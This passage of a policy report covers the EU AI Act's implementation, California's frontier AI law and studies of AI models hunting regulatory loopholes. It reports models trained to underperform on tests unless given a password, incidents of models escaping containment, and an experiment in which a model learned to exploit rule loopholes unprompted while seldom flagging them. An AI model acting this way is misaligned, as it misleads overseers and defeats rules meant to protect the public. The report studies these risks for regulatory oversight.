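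Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this period by three more. With the usual four weeks of public feedback, even an uncontested change takes about four months after the draft is published. The Commission cannot use this procedure to change the definition of an AI system, the list of banned practices or the dates on which duties begin.

### The code of practice and the standards

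Much of the detail is in documents that are not laws. Article 56 provides for a code of practice that explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The code was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply.

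For high-risk systems, the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards. A company that follows a recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement. Because EU law limits what private bodies may decide, a standard has this effect only after the Commission publishes a reference to it.

The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. Their committees work by consensus and rely heavily on experts from industry, who know how the products are built but whose employers will have to follow the standards. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41.

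Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, regard standards as a good place to close gaps in the Act. A standard could define what a company must publish before calling a model open-source, or how to count training spread over many separate computers, so the people drafting it would decide how large some loopholes are.

### What had been used by December 2026

| Measure | Who acted | When | Time taken |
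|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | AI Office and expert chairs | 10 July 2025 | 11 months after the Act entered into force |
| Appointment of the scientific panel | Commission | June 2026 | 22 months after the Act entered into force |
| Postponement of the high-risk duties | Parliament and Council | 27 July 2026 | 8 months after the Commission's proposal |
| Requests for information | AI Office | Autumn 2026 | Less than 4 months after its enforcement powers began |

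The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In its first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped its containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which does not mention any formal alert from the panel.

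Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. He also covers an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to go further if necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as training compute.

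The largest change to the Act came through the ordinary legislative process. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote of 16 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. It also banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

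Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes these changes as the first formal amendments since the Act's adoption. If so, the Commission did not use a delegated act to change the threshold or the high-risk list in the first two years. Parliament and the Council rewrote the timetable in eight months, although legislation is supposed to be slower than delegated acts. The Commission took longer than that to appoint its scientific panel.

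The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, with final dates as a backstop. This would have been adaptive regulation with an observable trigger. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, which let companies plan but apply whether or not the standards are finished.

There was a good case for the delay, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what compliance required. But it postpones the duties for the listed uses by 16 months and also gives companies longer to qualify for a partial exemption. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company now has until December 2027 to launch a recruitment tool that will stay largely outside the rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

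### When training compute misleads

DeepSeek has published enough figures to show how a capable model can stay far below 10^25. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter in use (a number the model learns) and each token, or piece of text, that the model reads. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

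That is a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further, rewarding it for correct answers, and released the resulting model, R1, in January 2025. It also used R1's answers to train smaller models, a technique called distillation. The table shows the models' scores on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. The compute figure for R1 is based on the assumption that a chip-hour of further training did as much computation as a chip-hour of the original training. DeepSeek adapted the small model from one by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the compute figure for it is based on the assumption that Alibaba trained the original on all 18 trillion tokens in its data.

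| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of the threshold | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 39% |
| R1, which is V3 after further training | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35% | 80% |
| Small model taught by R1 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 16% | 70% |

Further training added about 5% to the compute and doubled the model's score, raising it to the level of o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Distillation gave a much smaller model most of that ability. The Act's preamble counts the compute used for further training and for generating the smaller model's training data, but it does not mention the compute used to train the larger model.

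Computing at the time of use doesn't count. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an update that wrote an average of 23,000 tokens per question on the next year's contest, up from 12,000, and scored 87.5%, up from 70%. Some of the gain came from more training.

A mathematics contest is a poor measure of danger, and a distilled model can copy its teacher's skill in one subject without its wider abilities. The figures still show that compute is an unreliable predictor of capability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

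In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the threshold as a way only to select models for a closer look. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, while the model's capabilities become known only later. Bills and machine logs also record compute use. The threshold spares most small developers, who cannot afford a training run large enough to reach it. Heim and Koessler would not use it to decide which safety measures a model needs.

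Testing what a model can do, the obvious alternative, also has a loophole. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to perform badly on selected tests unless the user supplied a password. They compare this to the software that Volkswagen used to reduce its cars' emissions during official tests. A developer could also try to avoid the extra duties by choosing benchmarks on which its model does poorly.

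If compute is only a first filter, a provider whose model is wrongly included has to do some paperwork and argue its case to the Commission. Wrongly excluding a model is harder to correct, because the Commission has to notice the model and designate it. The case for using compute as a first filter therefore depends on whether the Commission uses that power, and the scientific panel that would help it has only existed since June 2026.

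### Three tiers of "avoision"

Yew and her co-authors use the word "avoision" for conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion. They looked for ways to follow the wording of the Act, defeat its purpose and save money. The incentive is substantial. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs, while fines for the most serious breaches reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Companies thus have a reason to escape the duties and a reason to do it without breaking the law. The researchers sort the methods into three tiers:

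- **Scope.** The company tries to stay outside the Act altogether. For example, it runs its model abroad and has an employee there read the output before deciding about a customer in the EU. It can then argue that only a human decision reached Europe.
- **Exemptions.** The company fits itself into an exception. It might release a model under an open-source licence to avoid some duties, but leave out the safety filters or make the model so expensive to run that few others can use it.
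- **Categories.** The company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a lighter set of duties. An AI tutor would be high-risk if sold for certain uses in schools, so the company markets it as a general-purpose model that happens to be good at teaching.

The first example resembles the case of a Californian employer that might stay outside the rules on automated decisions by having a human reviewer in name only. Lawmakers partly anticipated this. The Act's preamble extends the law to output that a company intends for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention. The researchers reply that the company could still deny that the AI produced the output. They also suggest that software which only advises a person might fall outside the definition of an AI system. That argument seems weak, since the definition lists recommendations as a type of output.

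The school example is more plausible. The researchers think it may already be happening, since developers promote general-purpose models to universities and schools. But under the Act, a system's purpose depends partly on how the provider advertises it, so a company using this loophole would have to sell to schools without promising them anything specific.

Most of the taxonomy is prediction. The researchers say there is little documentation so far of anyone avoiding the Act in these ways, so they rely on parallels. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, for instance, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover. The Act's high-risk duties have not started yet, so one would expect no cases whether or not the predictions are right.

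### Companies that grade themselves

An exemption in Article 6 lets providers decide whether the strictest duties apply. A system on the high-risk list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt. Software that sorts job applications by language may qualify, but not software that scores the applicants.

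The provider makes this judgment before selling the system. The 2024 text required it to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but not to get anyone's approval. Yew and colleagues call this the self-grading loophole and support proposals for independent assessment. According to the Act, the move to independent assessment should not be quick, because there are few experienced assessors.

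Article 80 is an anti-avoidance provision that lets national authorities reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to circumvent the rules. As with California's privacy clause, the authority has to show what the company intended, and a company can easily claim it made an honest mistake about what counts as a "narrow procedural task". The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples.

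### Models that stay inside the developer

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines models that developers use internally but don't sell. Companies use these models to write code, run experiments and help build the next generation of models. Staff may use versions with fewer safeguards than customers get, and give those versions access to internal systems. Because outsiders don't use these models, regulators don't get the user complaints, press reports or independent tests that reveal problems in public products.

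The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which seems to exclude models that a developer only uses internally. Kwon and Casper argue that recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, can still cover them. Under the recital, a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes a provider's own use.

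The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that the duties for models with systemic risk should always apply. The better reading is therefore that the Act covers the most powerful internal models once a developer starts using them. No court has ruled on this, and recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties.

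Even if the Act applies to models that a company keeps to itself, regulators would learn little about them. Under the code of practice, a provider writes a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a model that the provider doesn't release, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. The Office can demand more, but it first has to know which model to ask about. The questions it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 followed incidents that had already been in the news.

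Kwon and Casper also point out that internal models change constantly. A developer must reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but the developer decides which changes are material. Many small updates could add up to a different model without any one of them requiring a new report.

### How adaptive is the Act?

Schrepel compared the AI Act with seven other EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, covering subjects such as online platforms, data sharing, computer chips and cybersecurity. He checked each against 14 criteria, grouped under the four parts of his scheme, from monitoring to institutional learning. His two articles give these results:

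| Feature | Laws that have it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Regulators must collect some data on the law's effects | About 6 |
| Specific indicators to guide a review | 2 |
| Machine-readable reporting to regulators | 2 |
| Real-time monitoring | 1, for very large platforms only |
| Expert bodies with a mandate to propose changes | 1 |
| Anyone except the Commission can formally start a revision | 0 |

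The AI Act is one of the two laws with indicators and the only one with such expert bodies. Its AI Board, made up of member state representatives, can recommend changes, including to the lists of banned practices and high-risk systems. The Commission must review both lists every year and matters such as enforcement every four years. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) describes the Act as potentially among the most adaptive EU digital laws, citing its codes of practice and its regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision.

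The Act has gaps. It doesn't require anyone to report in a form that computers can analyse, and a review leads to a proposal only if the Commission thinks one is necessary. Schrepel suggests that member states with at least 35% of the EU's population should be able to demand a review, and that certain measurements, such as a set number of harmful incidents, should trigger one automatically.

His method records what the laws provide for, so it cannot show how well the provisions work. The AI Act does well by this measure, yet two of its main instruments were late, and its first amendment mostly postponed duties. A law with fewer review clauses and better-staffed regulators might adapt more. An automatic trigger would also depend on data that companies supply, which would give them some control over it. But he is probably right that depending on one institution is risky, because a slow or understaffed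 Commission would delay everything.

### California's frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also uses a compute threshold. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days.

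| | EU AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Can officials add a model below the threshold? | Yes, the Commission can | No |
| Can a developer argue that its model is an exception? | Yes | No |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature |
| When does someone review the number? | When the Commission thinks it necessary | Every year |

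California covers internal use more explicitly than the EU does. Large developers must assess the risk of catastrophe from their own use of their models and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Kwon and Casper object that the law requires an assessment before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company but does not define the word. The state also receives summaries without the underlying evidence and has no independent way to check them.

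The law's updating procedure is more regular than the European one but weaker. Each year California's Department of Technology must consider whether definitions such as "frontier model" still fit the technology and send recommendations to the legislature, but it cannot change the definitions itself. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency change the compute threshold by regulation. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. The law he signed a year later uses the same threshold but gives the state's agencies less power to change it.

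The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Until legislators act on them, a developer that matches a model trained with 10^26 operations using half the computing has no duties under the law for the new model.

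## An experiment in which AI models searched for loopholes

In the cases so far, the workarounds came from people, mostly advisers, engineers and lawyers whose time only clients with a lot at stake could afford. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether AI language models would also find loopholes, even when nobody asked for one.

### Why a regulation resembles a reward function

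Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring procedure is called the reward function.

A reward function seldom captures everything the developer wants. If human raters tend to prefer longer answers, the model learns to pad its answers. If a program checks computer code by running a few tests, the model may learn to write code that passes those tests and does nothing else. Researchers call this reward hacking.

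Liu and colleagues argue that regulations resemble reward functions because they set measurable targets, thresholds and exceptions, and leave much of their purpose unstated. Nvidia's A800 chip met the American export limits of 2022 much as a padded answer satisfies a rater. The comparison fits numerical limits best, because a program applies a reward function mechanically, whereas a judge can ask why a family set up an employee trust and refuse the tax relief.

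### The simulated settings

The researchers built 72 simulated settings, which they named SocioHack.

| Set | Settings | Source of the loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 32 | Real rules that authorities later amended |
| Synthetic | 20 | Invented rules with a loophole planted in them |
| Fictional | 20 | The synthetic settings, moved to imaginary worlds such as a magical academy |

For the historical set, the researchers collected documented loopholes from news reports, forums and policy papers. They restored each rule's earlier wording by removing the amendments that had closed its loopholes, and kept these amendments, called patches, as an answer key. The set includes rules on insiders' share sales, corporate tax, bankruptcy, drug patents and airline tickets.

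For the synthetic set, another AI model, GPT-5.1, wrote settings based on ten common kinds of loophole, such as bunching just below a threshold, and people checked each setting. The fictional versions keep the same rules and rewards but remove anything that resembles a real institution.

Each prompt described the setting, gave the model a role, listed the constraints and explained the scoring. In a social media setting, for instance, a plan earned one point per 1,000 views and lost 100 points if the platform suspended the account. The model's task was to write a plan that would score well, and the prompt did not mention loopholes.

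### How the training worked

The main model was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. Training in each setting repeated the same steps:

1. Qwen writes six plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, matches each plan to a fixed list of possible actions. It works out the consequences using instructions that Qwen never receives, then adds up the points.
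3. The training software gives each plan a reward and adjusts Qwen accordingly.
4. Gemini writes a patch against each successful exploit and adds it to the constraints in the next prompt.

Qwen produced 60 plans per setting, six in each of ten rounds. A plan that broke a constraint or an earlier patch earned nothing. Any other plan earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six plans in its round. Since each patch closed off a plan that had worked, Qwen had to find new ones to keep earning high rewards.

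### What the models found

Qwen's plans exploited the loopholes behind 61.25% of the historical patches, on average across the 32 settings. Of the strategies it found, 90.85% matched at least one known patch. Liu and colleagues compared these results with three search methods that used the same number of plans but did not train the model further.

| Method | Known patches matched | Strategies that matched a known patch |
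|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Sixty plans written in one batch | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Ten rounds with patches but no training | 42.81% | 79.32% |

The untrained model already covered more than half of the patches, so training improved an ability that the model mostly had. Training also made the search more direct. The trained model's first strategy in each setting matched 44% of the patches on average, compared with 34% for the single batch.

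Training had no clear advantage on the planted loopholes. It found 52% of them in both the synthetic and the fictional settings. The best alternative found about as many in the synthetic settings, and the single batch found 61% in the fictional ones. The researchers explain that each of these settings has one main weakness, which leaves little to learn once it is found. But the best version of Qwen trained only on historical rules beat direct training on the planted sets by more than 15 percentage points. Practice on real rules seems to have taught it something general about finding gaps.

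After the researchers removed near-duplicates, strategies that matched no known patch made up 12.8% of the historical strategies, 34.2% of the synthetic ones and 32.6% of the fictional ones. These strategies would not necessarily work as loopholes. Gemini rated the feasibility of the trained model's strategies at about 2.8 out of 4 in the historical settings and 1.9 in the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues say that legal experts would have to verify any such plan before anyone treated it as usable.

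Four other downloadable models given the same training matched 46% to 52% of the historical patches. The researchers did not test the strongest commercial models, which might do better.

Common safeguards had little effect. Qwen often refused when the researchers told it to hack the system, but almost never when they asked for a high score. When asked afterwards whether its own strategies were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes. Raising the scoring penalties up to 20-fold delayed the first success but barely changed how many patches it matched.

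The researchers also tried to suppress the behaviour during training in three high-stakes settings. Without these defences, Qwen matched 40% of the patches to a rule on insiders' share sales, 80% in international corporate tax and 90% in bankruptcy, an average of 70%. The best defence, which made Qwen's answers less varied, cut the average to 57%.

### Why patching did not end the search

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five historical settings. Qwen found 219 different loopholes and the software added 198 patches, but new loopholes kept appearing until the end. In drug patents and credit cards, later plans kept the same trick and changed the wording to fit the patches. Many patches had banned the visible form of an exploit but not the mechanism that made it profitable. Similarly, when the government extended national insurance to exchange-traded goods, employers responded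 by paying staff in wine.

The contest resembles Kane's regulatory dialectic, but the gains from avoidance shrank. In three of the five settings, the highest score came within 13 rounds, and later exploits generally scored lower. A regulator who only wanted to limit the damage might count that as a partial success.

The simulated regulator noticed every successful exploit and responded before the next round, while BIS took between eight and 49 months to answer workarounds to its chip rules. Unlike real regulators, however, the simulated one could only add specific prohibitions. The researchers did not test a general anti-avoidance clause, a licensing system or a court that could consider the purpose of a scheme, so the result is evidence only against narrow patches.

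### How far the results reach

AI models scored the plans and decided which of them matched a historical patch. To check the matching, two people independently labelled 100 pairs of plans and patches, and a third settled their disagreements. Gemini agreed with the final label on 93. In three of the seven errors, it had counted a plan as an exploit when the plan was ordinary compliance with the patch, such as removing consent boxes that a company had ticked in advance.

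People also checked how Gemini had translated 64 plans into actions, and 90% of their judgments accepted the translation. Some rewards may still have been based on misread plans.

Another concern is that Qwen learned to please Gemini, the scorer, instead of exploiting the rules. The researchers showed Qwen 441 pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing, and mostly favoured whichever plan came first. The researchers take this as evidence that Qwen was not exploiting Gemini's preferences, but the evidence is weak because training can shape a model's answers without enabling it to predict their scores.

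Memory is harder to rule out, because Qwen's original training data probably included articles about many of these scandals. In the drug-patent setting, its exploits led to patches in the same order as the actual reforms of 2003 and 2013, followed by limits that Congress has only debated. The researchers present this as a sign that the model can anticipate reform, but it may have read about both the reforms and the proposals. The fictional settings show that it can find a gap without a familiar name attached. However, they disguise only the synthetic rules, not the historical ones, so they do not show how much of the 61.25% came from memory.

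The scoring also favours plans that combine many tricks. One airline plan matched nine of the ten patches in its setting. Real firms have to pay for advice, keep records, persuade customers and banks to take part, and possibly face years of litigation, all of which the simulation reduced to points.

### What experts found when they checked the work

Tax lawyers can partly check whether the strategies that models propose would work. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reconstructed 36 known American tax strategies, which took at least nine hours of expert time each. They gave two models the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked for a complete strategy. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 plans from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and seven of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the strategies had appeared in public sources,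 so these low scores suggest that the models had not simply memorised them.

One of the 11 appeared to be new. The researchers found no earlier description of it in court decisions or official documents. It combined existing provisions so that one investor in a shared fund received most of a loss and little of the matching gain.

Models were poor judges of whether a strategy worked. The researchers altered one step in each known strategy so that it would certainly fail, and Claude Sonnet 4 still called 20 of the 36 altered versions viable. The models' grades for complete strategies agreed only loosely with the expert's. This suggests that Gemini's matching of plans to patches, which people had checked, is more reliable than its feasibility ratings.

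*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) set a harder task. Lawyers made small changes to real statutes that looked sensible but broke something important, such as a narrower definition that might release companies from most of their duties. Models then had to find the flaw as if they were reviewing the text for Australia's parliamentary drafting office. The best of six models found 10% of the flaws, with a wide margin of error. The test required one particular answer from a long text, while SocioHack gave credit for any match among 60 plans. This test and the tax study used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably do better.

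### Whom cheap searching helps

If searching for loopholes became cheaper, more people could afford tax avoidance. A scheme that costs £20,000 in fees is no use to a shopkeeper who would save £5,000, but at £200 it becomes attractive. An AI system could also vary the scheme for each client, so HMRC would save less work by using its power to apply one panel opinion to many users, and standards in general would take more work to apply.

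Firms have other advantages over regulators. They can adopt new software without a public procurement process, and they know their own business. They can also try thousands of plans in private and use only the best, while the regulator must publish its rules for everyone to study.

Regulators, however, decide when a rule appears, so they can search it for gaps first. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2022) explain in *Shelter Check* why this takes less work than searching the existing law. Suppose there are 100,000 tax provisions and rulings, and a scheme combines two of them. Checking one new provision against all of them takes 100,000 comparisons, while checking every existing pair takes 100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2, or about 5 billion.

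The lower cost helps firms too, because they can run the same 100,000 comparisons on the day the law is published. The regulator can search first, but it loses that advantage if it does not look. It can also require licences or disclosure, which reduce the value of a private discovery. Blair-Stanek and his colleagues proposed that taxpayers should have to report any strategy found with AI tools that the general public cannot use, because they worried that large accounting firms would build such tools for their best clients. The exemption for public tools now leaves a large gap, since anyone can pay for a very capable model.

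Finding a loophole sooner helps only if someone is willing to close it. BIS's own advice had left rented computing power outside its export rules, so software that found loopholes faster would have saved little of the time BIS took to act on AI chips.

### Testing laws before they take effect

*Shelter Check* describes a tax loophole that early testing might have prevented. In 1974 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, ruled that certain shares had a value of zero for tax purposes, which normally hurts the taxpayer. The accounting firm PwC later combined this ruling with another provision to bring clients' foreign cash home untaxed. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006. If the IRS had checked the ruling against existing law in 1974, it might have limited or dropped it.

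The three researchers propose letting judges, congressional staff and tax officials run their drafts through such a tool, with human lawyers reviewing each warning. They think the tool should err towards raising too many warnings, because lawyers are good at dismissing an implausible scheme but bad at imagining one that nobody has tried.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, built a prototype by translating selected laws into formal rules, including the company residence test from the De Beers case, and simulating many ways for a multinational to organise its subsidiaries. All the structures they compared did the same business, so in a neutral tax system they should have earned similar profits after tax. Some earned far more, and the most profitable structures relied unusually often on two Dutch provisions. This pointed to a well-known avoidance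 scheme that companies had used until about 2020.

The method shows which laws a scheme depends on, so officials can check the reasoning without trusting a model's judgment. But people must encode the laws first. The researchers chose a few they knew were relevant, which made the task much easier than finding an unknown scheme in a whole tax code. They suggest that public bodies could eventually test new laws this way.

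People already do similar work by hand. Yew and colleagues' taxonomy of ways around the AI Act is one attempt to find a law's weaknesses on paper, and some governments use "policy stress-testing" to examine how a policy would cope with different futures. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) adapts this technique by applying a university's published rules, unchanged, to increasingly capable hypothetical AI systems until the rules no longer give a complete answer.

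Estonia has gone furthest towards using AI for this purpose. An amendment meant to raise tax on online gambling named games of skill but left out games of chance, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*. The omission made online casinos tax-free for 2026, at a cost of about €2 million a month. Finance Minister Jürgen Ligi blamed legislators, ERR News reported in *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*.

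A member of the public built an AI checker that flagged the error, and Prime Minister Kristen Michal urged parliament to consider such tools (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). Estonia now uses AI to look for legal errors before bills become law, according to AInauten's *The $28 Million Mistake That Inspired Estonia’s AI ‘Fuckup Finder’*, a summary of a magazine report. A missing phrase is one of the easier faults to find, so the example gives little evidence of whether AI can find schemes that combine several correctly drafted laws.

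Most other governments in Stokel-Walker's survey use AI for clerical work. British officials use it to sort consultation responses, Italy's Senate uses it to group similar amendments, and New Zealand's drafting office has tested it on explanatory notes. These uses save time but do not involve searching for loopholes.

Some uses of AI may add to the problem. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that congressional staff are writing bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and that the lawyers who correct the drafts say this takes longer than drafting them. This leaves the lawyers less time to look for loopholes.

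### AI systems built to obey the law

Some legal scholars propose "law-following AI", meaning AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal methods. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, which discusses AI in government agencies, concedes that such agents could still use loopholes, because loopholes "remain legal by definition". Capable systems would be good at finding them. There is also a practical difficulty, because the models Liu and colleagues tested refused requests that sounded harmful but readily wrote plans that defeated a rule's purpose.

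The size of this problem depends on how the law treats avoidance. The EU's Digital Markets Act makes circumvention itself a breach, so a system that obeyed the law would have to refuse to help a gatekeeper circumvent the act. Using a scheme that can be cancelled under the British tax rule is not a crime, so a system that refused only illegal acts might still recommend one.

LawAI suggests that Congress should approve each use of AI in sensitive areas of government, such as criminal investigations, before it begins. Lawmakers would examine the particular system and its safeguards, much as the Senate questions a nominee for high office, and could reject it for reasons that earlier lawmakers had not anticipated. The approval would work like a license for the system itself. LawAI acknowledges that this would add to the work of a legislature that often struggles to pass ordinary bills. The approval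 requirement would not cover private companies.
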